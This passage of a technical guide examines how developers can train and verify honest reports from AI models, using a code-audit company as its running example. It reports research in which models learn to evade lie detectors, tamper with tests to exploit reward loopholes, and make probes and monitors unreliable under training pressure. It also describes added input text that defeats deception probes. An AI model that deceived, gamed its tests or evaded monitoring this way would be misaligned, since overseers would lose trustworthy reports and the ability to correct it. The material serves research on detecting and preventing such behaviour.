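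For the code company, this means an audit verdict is not always the right label for teaching honesty. Suppose the model calls a patch clean because it can't recognise the flaw. Training it to reply "my verdict was false" would reward it for saying something it doesn't believe. The company should instead use audits of flaws the model already recognises to teach it to admit false verdicts, and use the other audits to teach it to recognise the flaws it misses.

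A drawback of the method is that it made the model less likely to follow the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, when a user's request conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. In the main test, the model had to disobey the system prompt to confess, so some of its apparent honesty may come from being more likely to disobey. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

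To leave the working model unchanged, the researchers also had the fine-tuned model answer questions about jobs that the original GPT-4.1 had done. Detection was slightly worse and the recovered details were considerably worse, but both were still much better than when the original model answered. The fine-tuned model was also easier to mislead when it answered for the original model. A harmless cover story did not reduce how much it revealed about its own secret objective on three of four jobs, but did reduce how much it revealed about the original model's.

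### Models that read activations

A confession depends on the model's willingness to confess. An activation oracle works from the model's activations instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A probe answers only the one question it was trained on, whereas an oracle accepts any question. It works as follows:

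1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer. During training, adjust its weights to make the correct answer more likely.

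The formula scales the added activation to the same norm as the oracle's own activation, because activations from different layers can differ greatly in size.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions the model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded stretch of text. This last kind needs no labelling because the answers are already in the text. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

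They tested the oracles on secret-keeping models made by Cywiński and colleagues, including 20 of the models described earlier that hint at a secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from these fine-tuned models.

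An accuracy of 21% is impressive for a word that never appears in the text, but the oracle is still wrong almost four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses incorrectly, and that it usually answers even when its confidence is low because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. An investigator could use its answers as leads to check by other means, but they aren't reliable enough to establish whether a particular model is hiding something.

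It can also be unclear whether an oracle's answer comes from the model's knowledge or its own. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate. If the code company asked an oracle whether its model had noticed a flaw, the oracle might reconstruct the patch and find the flaw itself. The company could test for this by giving the same oracle the patch as ordinary text. If the oracle did equally well, its answers from the activations would not be evidence that the model had noticed anything.

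To rule out this shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. The name doesn't contain the person's favourite food, so the oracle had to get it from what the model had learned. With the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

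### Why planted properties may be easier to find

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. Li and colleagues put the objective in the prompt. The models with secret words were fine-tuned to have them, and the "quirky" models described earlier were fine-tuned to have their quirks. A matching control without the planted property lets researchers count false reports.

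An objective in the prompt is probably the easiest to report, since the model only has to repeat text it can still read. Li and colleagues caution that their results might not hold for an objective that a model learns in training. Even an honest model may pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

Fine-tuning a model for a single purpose can also leave unusually clear traces in its activations. To reduce these traces, the makers of some of the secret-keeping models used training data that was 90% ordinary conversations. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained with 50% ordinary conversations, and the oracle had to identify what kind of bad advice each model had learned to give. It matched an existing method, but both averaged only 2 points out of 5, which means they identified the subject, such as risky finance, without recognising that anything was wrong.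 Even these models differ from the originals in only one or two ways, while training a commercial model changes many things at once.

Natural cases are hard to label. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the same wrong answer can be a deception from one model and a mistake from another, so a transcript doesn't settle which it is. Some cases are clearer, such as coding agents that tampered with the program that scored them and could later report that this was against their instructions. But a test set of only clear cases, like labels for only the easy patches, leaves out the cases for which people most need the method.

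The code company could plant something closer to its real problem by reusing the model from its relabelling experiment, which it trained on patches with one kind of flaw relabelled as clean. It could then check whether questioning or an oracle reveals that the model still recognises that kind of flaw. Running the same check on a second model that has never learned about that kind of flaw would show how often these methods report knowledge the model doesn't have.

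### When a lie detector influences the reward

Training a model against a dishonesty detector might make the model honest, or it might only teach the model to avoid triggering the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied which of these happens, using 65,000 conversations that each came with a truthful and a deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation.

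Their set-up resembles the code company's. Expensive labellers recognise every lie, but cheap ones prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Training goes through these steps:

1. The expensive labellers mark 5% of the data, and a probe learns from their labels to detect lies.
2. The probe checks the rest of the data and warns about answers that it considers deceptive.
3. Simulated labellers choose between the answers. A truthful answer is worth 1 to them, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.
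4. The model learns from these choices.

If a detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$. This is less than the reward for the truth whenever $t$ exceeds one third, so even a weak detector should favor honesty if it keeps catching the same share of the model's lies during training. In the experiments, a detector that caught well over a third of lies was often not enough to make the model honest.

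The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their relative rewards. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from fixed pairs of answers written before training. The table shows three of the resulting models, each judged on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught before training | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
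|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | about 80% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model that writes its own answers in training gets direct feedback on which lies succeed.

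A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original model, also helped to keep the model honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty helped because the original model had already been trained to be honest. If the code company started from a model fine-tuned on the reviewer's verdicts, the same penalty would help to preserve the reviewer's mistakes.

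Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm with little exploration, a strong penalty and a separate monitor that training doesn't use. They simulated the labellers with a fixed rule and used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at a given detection rate, so a more capable training process may need a better detector.

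### Probes as rewards

A probe can supply far more rewards than a trusted labeller when a property is expensive to measure. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model makes up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims with a web search, and probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT learned to predict its verdicts. When these probes marked a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the reward.

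Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. The finished system made 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this reduction came from using the probes after training to find claims and choose the best of 32 replies. The trained model by itself made 10% fewer. It made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the result can't reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

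The probes in this study read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained. They never read the activations of the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but add that further training might change this.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes more directly, as part of the loss. If $z$ is a probe's score for a token, with positive values for the unwanted property, the token adds

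$$\max(0,\,1+z)$$

to the loss. Training changes the model's weights until the scores fall below −1, while a KL penalty limits other changes. When the probe stayed fixed, this failed. In the experiments on harmful requests, the loss fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe on the current model's activations, harmfulness fell substantially.

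They also used updated probes to make Qwen3-14B more honest, as measured by MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes at each layer. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are for the versions of each model that scored best on the same 100 prompts. With so few prompts, each score also has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, but even the smallest gain is about 0.16.

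New probes trained on the finished models detected dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is evidence that training on a model's internals does not always make them useless for later checks. But the researchers tested these probes on the same kind of data used for the training signal, and they leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

Training against a probe also teaches a model only what to avoid. The models trained against a harmfulness probe almost never refused openly, and often treated harmful requests as harmless or wrote incoherent text. The models trained for honesty gave coherent answers, but a code model could still pass a lie detector by writing analyses too vague to be false.

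Studies disagree about how much it matters whether training can adjust the model directly through the probe, as it did here. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if its score is used only as a reward. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to filter the training data for a model that tended to write out reasoning after it had already settled on an answer. On one set of programming problems, the fixed probe ranked the trained model's responses perfectly throughout. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary penalty based on a probe's score was enough to make the probe unreliable.

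### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tasks whose rewards had loopholes. In the main task, the model could earn the reward for correct code by interfering with the tests. They penalised the model whenever a monitor detected this, using either a probe or a judge (a language model that reads the response). With both kinds of monitor, most of the ten training runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole.

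The monitors' errors were a problem partly because they followed a pattern. The researchers also built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, exploiting the loophole earned an average reward of 0.8, while a real attempt earned about 1.25. No strategy could improve the model's odds of evading these monitors because their errors were random, whereas real monitors, like the code reviewer, make systematic errors that a model can learn.

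Four language models did about equally well as judges before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as training went on. The model solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training with the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the standard judge. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped one judge and harmed another.

Small or rare penalties didn't stop the model from exploiting the loophole. Large penalties stopped it more often but also made evasion more likely. With probes, it helped to discard the flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The probes then stayed accurate as the model's activations changed, though the model still exploited the loophole in some runs. Easier problems also helped, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Without any monitor, the model exploited the loophole in every run on the hard problems and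 in 60% of runs on the easy ones.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a medical chatbot trained with a biased evaluator, which gave a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Together, a better judge, a lower threshold and easier questions cut the rate of false agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge stopped the model from making up facts for a higher score, but an improved probe reduced this by only 9 points. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers knew in advance what each loophole was.

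### Keeping one detector out of training

Developers can still use a detector that they keep out of training to check whether the model became honest. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, another post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why this can be better than training against the detector. In the post's example, 90% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, and 90% of aligned models pass a test. Suppose that 10% of misaligned models also pass. Out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. If the developers had trained every model to pass, all 100 might pass, and a model that passed would still have only a 10% chance of being aligned.

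The benefit is small if aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. In one of the post's cases, 1% of models are aligned, and these are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Testing also requires more training runs, since only 18 out of 100 models pass in the first example. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are better used in training and others better kept for testing. The choice affects how well builders can measure alignment and how much retraining they have to do.

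A detector kept out of training can still lose accuracy when a model is trained against another detector. For three runs trained against one judge, Wong and colleagues also checked the responses with three other judges. The first judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' by 30% to 34%, although the model had never received a reward from them. Judges built on similar language models, with the same prompt, probably share many weaknesses. A reserve detector should therefore work differently from the one used in training, for example a probe if training uses a judge. Even then, developers should rarely look at its results, because repeatedly changing the training until those results look good is a slow way of training against the reserve detector.

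Developers have a similar reason not to reward or penalise a model's chain of thought, which people and other models can use to monitor the model's behaviour. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalties based on the chain of thought failed to stop misbehaviour and made the reasoning less informative. They also cite later evidence that penalties based only on a model's output can make the reasoning less informative. Hiding the chain of thought from the graders therefore removes the direct pressure on it, but doesn't guarantee that it stays informative.

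Developers can easily expose a model's chain of thought to graders by mistake during training. OpenAI found that this had happened with automated graders in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Its published analysis of the consequences included evidence that the mistake hadn't made the models harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI has also released tests of how well a chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour, with results for several earlier models, so that developers can track changes over time.

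A chain of thought can also become less useful to a monitor if the model does less of its reasoning in visible text, even if no grader ever sees that text. In September 2026, safety researchers argued that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra seemed to do this, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

The number of known flaws limits how well the code company can train and test a detector. Suppose it trains a probe to recognise false "clean" verdicts, and in cross-validation the probe catches 69 of the 75 flaws in the training audits, or 92%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, so the company can't tell whether the probe meets Cundy and Gleave's recommendation. Splitting the audits to train a second, independent detector would leave each with about 37 flaws. The company would do better to train the model on the audit verdicts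 and keep the probe in reserve. If it later wants to use a probe as a reward on the unaudited patches, it should first buy enough new audits to build another probe for checking.

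## Testing a finished model before relying on its reports

After training, the company has a model, a probe it kept in reserve, and 500 random audits it hasn't used yet. Before looking at those audits, it should choose one model, one prompt and one threshold above which a prediction counts as a flag. If it tries several models on the audits and keeps the best, that model's score will be partly luck.

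### Accuracy and calibration on random audits

Suppose the model flags 37 of the 500 patches, and the audits confirm 23 of these flags. The table compares the model with a pure evaluator simulator, which flags exactly the patches the reviewer would flag.

| | Of 15 flaws the reviewer caught | Of 10 flaws he missed | False alarms on 475 clean patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 15 | 8 | 14 | 96.8% |
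| Evaluator simulator | 15 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

The simulator has higher accuracy than the company's model, but it misses 40% of the flaws, while the company's model misses only 8%. AUROC also makes the simulator look better than it is. The simulator scores 0.80 because it ranks 15 of the 25 flaws above every clean patch and the other ten no better than chance.

The company also needs to check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patches given a 30% chance of a flaw are flawed, and likewise for other probabilities. With only 25 flaws, it can check this only for a couple of broad groups. Suppose the model gives the 37 flagged patches an average probability of 49%, or about 18 flaws, and the audits find 23. For the other 463 patches, the model predicts 3 flaws and the audits find 2. More of the flagged patches were flawed than the model predicted, but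 the difference may be due to chance, because the true share of flaws among such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%, which includes the predicted 49%.

Ten of the 485 patches that the reviewer passes are flawed, so a calibration test would catch a simulator that gives these patches almost no chance of a flaw. But a simulator that gave each of them a 2.1% chance would be well calibrated and still could not distinguish the ten flawed patches from the rest.

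### Correcting an estimate with the audits

Sometimes the company needs a total rather than a verdict on each patch. Suppose it has another 100,000 patches from the same teams and period, none of them used in training, and wants to know what share is flawed. It could average the model's predictions, which may be biased, or use only the 500 audits, which are few. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older method for surveys, combines the two:

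$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

The first term is the average prediction on the $N$ new patches $\tilde x_i$. The second is the average error on the $n$ audited patches $x_j$, whose audit verdicts are $z_j$. If the model's predictions average 4.0% on the new patches and 4.2% on the audited ones, and the audit verdicts average 5.0%, the corrected estimate is 4.0 + (5.0 − 4.2) = 4.8%.

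The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z-f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}.$$

With $N$ so large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the model's errors on the 500 audits. If the flagged patches all have about the same predicted probability, and the unflagged patches all have about the same lower one, the standard error is about 0.68 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for the audits alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that the number of gold labels needed falls by roughly the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Here that share is about half, so 500 audits with predictions give about the same precision as 1,000 audits without them.

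The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does make other assumptions:

- The audited patches and the new ones come from the same distribution. Random selection from the same pool ensures this, but a later month's patches may differ.
- The model was trained on neither set. If it had memorised the audited patches, its errors on them would be too small, and so would the correction.
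- The audit verdicts are right.
- There are enough audits for the usual normal approximation, which is rough with only 25 flaws.

When the same gold labels have to both train the model and correct the estimate, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains several models, each on all but one part of the labels. It then measures each model's errors on the part left out.

Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every prediction by a weight $\lambda$ chosen from the data. A weight of 0 uses only the audits, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 4.9%.

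The company should make this correction even if the model agrees closely with its auditors. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that treat a language model's scores as human judgements. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the model's agreement with people was "almost perfect". Comparing two teams' flaw rates using raw predictions could produce a false finding, because the model may be biased differently on each team's code.

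However, a good corrected estimate isn't evidence that a model is honest. The simulator would predict flaws in 3.0% of the new patches and 3.0% of the audited ones, which gives a corrected estimate of 5.0%. Its standard error would be 0.63 points, slightly smaller than that of the company's model. The correction uses the audits to account for the flaws that the simulator never reports, but it doesn't identify which patches contain them.

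### Flaws that the reviewer missed

The best evidence against a simulator comes from the ten missed flaws. The model flags 8 of the 10, so the estimate of its catch rate is 80%. For the range of plausible values, the company can use the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

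Here $z$ sets the confidence level, 95%, and isn't the target property. The model's interval runs from 49% to 94%, and the simulator's, for 0 out of 10, runs from 0% to 28%. This is strong evidence that the model isn't a pure simulator, but it doesn't establish that the model catches even half of the flaws the reviewer misses.

The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 55% to 105% for the model and from 0% to 0% for the simulator. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Bayesian interval for the model here is 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for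 fewer than 15 cases.

The company would need roughly 60 missed flaws, and so about 3,000 random audits, to narrow the interval to about 10 points either side of 80%. It would need more if the flaws came in clusters. If six of the ten flaws came from one engineer repeating the same mistake, they would effectively be one test of the model rather than six.

The company also has to weigh the catch rate against the false alarms. Of the 485 patches that the reviewer passed, the company's model flags 22, and 8 of those (36%) are flawed. Among all the patches he passed, 2.1% are flawed, so the flags would save an auditor a lot of work.

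### Edits that change the property but not its usual signs

A model can flag the right patches for the wrong reason, for instance because careless teams write short comments. Random audits can't reveal this as long as the pattern holds. Engineers can break the pattern deliberately by writing versions of a patch that differ in only one respect:

| | Check runs before the text is used | Check runs after the text is used |
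|---|---|---|
| Comment reads "input validated" | Clean | Flawed |
| No comment | Clean | Flawed |

All four versions contain the same check, and only its position matters. The probability of a flaw should change between the columns but not between the rows. If it changes between the rows, the model is relying on the comment.

Simple edits of this kind have exposed serious failures. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that seemed to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, when tested on statements without negations. When the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

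The edit itself can leave a detectable trace. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models pairs of arithmetic problems that differed only in whether an earlier step contained a wrong answer. A probe could have learned to recognise odd-looking numbers instead of errors, so they also trained it on four types of error and tested it on a fifth. The code company could likewise hold out one kind of edit for testing.

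Making edited pairs takes much less work than finding missed flaws. If the model gives the flawed version the higher probability of being flawed in 90 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 83% to 94%. That rate applies only to the kinds of edits that the engineers thought of. Some edits also go wrong, so an auditor should check a sample of the pairs.

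### When the report and the probe disagree

The next test compares the model's reports with the reserve probe's readings of its activations. Both must have the same false-alarm rate, because a probe with a lower threshold will catch more flaws whatever the activations contain.

A worse model than the one above might report only 3 of the 10 missed flaws, while the probe flags those 3 and 5 more. If the model and the probe were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same one about 1 time in 16, so even this gap could be chance. If the gap holds up on more audits, the model may be hiding flaws, but there are at least three other explanations.

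The probe may have learned something other than the property. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. But all the lies came from the same role-play prompt and all the honest answers from short direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found direct signs of this. Some models that were told to lie gave the correct answer anyway, and the probe scored those cases as deceptive just as reliably as real lies. Probes also make ordinary mistakes. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model's own account of which ingredients it would use predicted its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best probe.

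The information may also be in the activations without the model using it when it answers. On questions that a model in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) had answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar result for models that count repeated actions in videos. For clips with many repetitions, one model's answers were off by 6.35 on average and a probe's by only 2.75. Nobody had given these models a reason to misreport the count. Goel and colleagues' probes detected a planted error almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Whatever the probes detected evidently had little to do with whether the model corrected the error.

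Finally, the question or the answer format may lose the information. A model that gives a patch a 30% chance of a flaw can honestly answer "clean" when it has to choose one word, while a probe with a 20% threshold flags the same patch. Models may also favour one answer word whatever the input. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) corrected for this, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When Goel and colleagues asked for confidence in a fixed format, the models gave only two values and were wrong about equally often at both.

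Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something in a model's activations counts as a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree and suggests a check for the patches.

| Standard | What it requires | Check on the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is right where the model should know the answer | Score the probe on obvious flaws as well as missed ones |
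| Coherence | Readings of related statements fit together | The probabilities for "has a flaw" and "has no flaw" add up to about 100% |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Use the probe on other programming languages without refitting it |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Shift the activations and see whether the model's proposed repair changes |

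Accuracy alone is too weak a test because other properties can match the truth on every test case. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "true and believed by most Westerners". The reviewer's opinion can likewise pass both the accuracy and coherence tests on patches that he judged correctly.

Use is the hardest standard to test, but testing it reveals the most about honesty. Suppose the company asks the model to tidy up a patch, and the model moves the check to the right place without saying so, yet answers "clean" when asked about the original. If shifting the activations in the probe's direction changes the repair, the model is using information that contradicts its answer. A dishonest report is then the most likely explanation, though training on the reviewer's verdicts may be its only cause. If the shift changes nothing, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't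 use.

Agreement between probe and report is weaker evidence than it looks, because both will be wrong about the same flaws if both learned from the reviewer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also points out that a linear probe can fail to find information that is present in a more complicated form.

### New kinds of input

The tests so far use patches like those the model learned from. The company may later use the model on code in another language or from a newly acquired firm. Recent studies of probes for lying show that a near-perfect detector can do very badly on a new kind of case. The table gives AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

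| Study | Probe trained on | New kind of case | AUROC on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Lies told on instruction | Three other kinds of lie | 0.67 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | Role-played deception | Concealed insider trading; deliberate underperformance | 0.61 to 0.87 |
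| Kumar, largest model | False answers on instruction | Role-played deception; contradicting its own beliefs | 0.46; 0.15 |
| Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Facts, logic, fiction, ethics or definitions | Giving up a right answer to agree with the user | About 0.55 |

The probes in the first, third and fourth rows scored at least 0.95 on the kind of lie they were trained on. Kumar's 0.15 is worse than guessing, since the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The last row matters most here because a model that drops its own answer to match the user's belief is doing almost exactly what an evaluator simulator does, and probes for ordinary truth hardly detected it.

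The activations usually contained the information. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of case together, and it did well on each kind. Kumar's probes fell to chance level on the largest model when the text imitated a pirate or a poet, but probes trained on four such styles averaged 0.98 on four others. More data of the same kind doesn't improve results on new kinds in this way. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, scores on new kinds of lie began to fall after about 560 training examples, while scores on the familiar kind kept rising. A company that chose its probe by its score on familiar lies would have picked one that did worse on new kinds.

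Deliberate evasion is even harder to detect. Kumar cites 2025 work by Bailey and colleagues in which text added to the input cut the share of deception that probes caught to almost zero.

These results concern probes, and a model's own reports may transfer better or worse. To find out before release, the company can leave one kind of flaw or one team's patches out of training, then test the model on them. For a new programming language, it needs new random audits. If flaws are as common in that language, 300 audits would include about 15, enough to notice a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline.

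### Random audits after release

Patches, teams and habits change, so a test done before release becomes less informative over time. The company should keep auditing a few randomly chosen patches, including ones the model labels clean.

In the held-out set, 2 of the 463 unflagged patches were flawed, or about 0.4%. Suppose the company audits 20 random unflagged patches a week and investigates whenever it finds at least two flaws in four weeks. If the rate stays at 0.4%, this happens by chance in about 5% of four-week periods. If a new kind of flaw raises the rate to 3%, the company finds enough flaws to investigate within four weeks about 70% of the time. The company would need about 300 audits in a row without a flaw to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

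Once the company has counted the new audits as test results, it can add them to the training data. After each retraining, it has to measure the model's errors again before correcting any estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a correction measured for one model fits another.

If a property becomes known after a delay, later outcomes can replace some of the audits, provided that the model's advice didn't affect those outcomes. For example, a patient may survive because they followed the model's advice to go to hospital. If nobody can ever measure the property, the company can rely only on edited cases and tests on simpler inputs.

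The table lists the main failures that these tests can reveal.

| Failure | Sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies the reviewer | High accuracy, but few missed flaws caught | Train a separate output on audits, and buy more of them |
| The probabilities are off | The audits find many more or fewer flaws than predicted | Adjust the probabilities on some audits and check them on others |
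| The model relies on superficial signs | Answers change with the comment, not with the code | Train on edited pairs and test on new kinds of edit |
| The probe reads the wrong property | It fails on negations, new styles or other subjects | Train it on more varied cases before comparing it with the report |
| The model doesn't use what it represents | The probe beats the report, but shifting the activations changes nothing | Fine-tune the answers on audits, or use the probe's output |
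| The model denies what it uses | It repairs a flaw that it reports as absent | Stop relying on its answers, and look for rewards that favour denial |
| The inputs have changed | Random audits find more flaws in unflagged patches | Audit the new kind of patch, retrain and repeat the tests |
| There are too few gold labels | The interval includes both good and useless models | Buy more audits, and until then use the model only to choose patches for auditing |
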